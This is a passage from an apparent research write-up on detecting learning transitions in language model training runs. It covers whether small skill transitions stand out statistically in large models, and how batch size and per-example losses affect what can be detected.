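The detection results cover smaller models than the available checkpoints do. Skill-agnostic methods have located boundaries in models as large as Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion weights and shows the same three phases that Li and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues followed models with up to 13 billion weights, but they used probes, which are not skill-agnostic.

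### Do small transitions leave a signal?

A larger model may learn so many things at once that no single transition stands out. Suppose a model learns 10,000 skills at random times, each over 1% of the run. On average it is learning 100 at any moment, and chance makes that number vary by about 10. If 50 more skills begin together, the increase is five times the usual variation and easy to see. With 1 million skills, the average is 10,000 and the usual variation is 100, so an increase of 50 would be only half the usual variation and too small to notice. Measures of the whole model also work less well in small testbeds once transitions overlap.

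Some transitions may be much larger than others and therefore easier to detect. A change that many other skills depend on, such as the formation of induction heads, could affect enough of the network to stand out even while thousands of smaller changes are under way. Larger batches also help because they reduce noise in the logged loss. A batch of 16.8 million tokens, eight times the size of Pythia's, should reduce that noise by a factor of about 2.8 and make smaller drops visible.

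But less noise doesn't help if the transitions overlap so much that no gaps remain between them, as the drops in single-token losses did in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. So measures of a whole large model will probably show only a few broad changes. Smaller changes may still be detectable in groups of examples or in single components, because each contains fewer overlapping changes. Starting with per-example losses takes less compute than starting with components.
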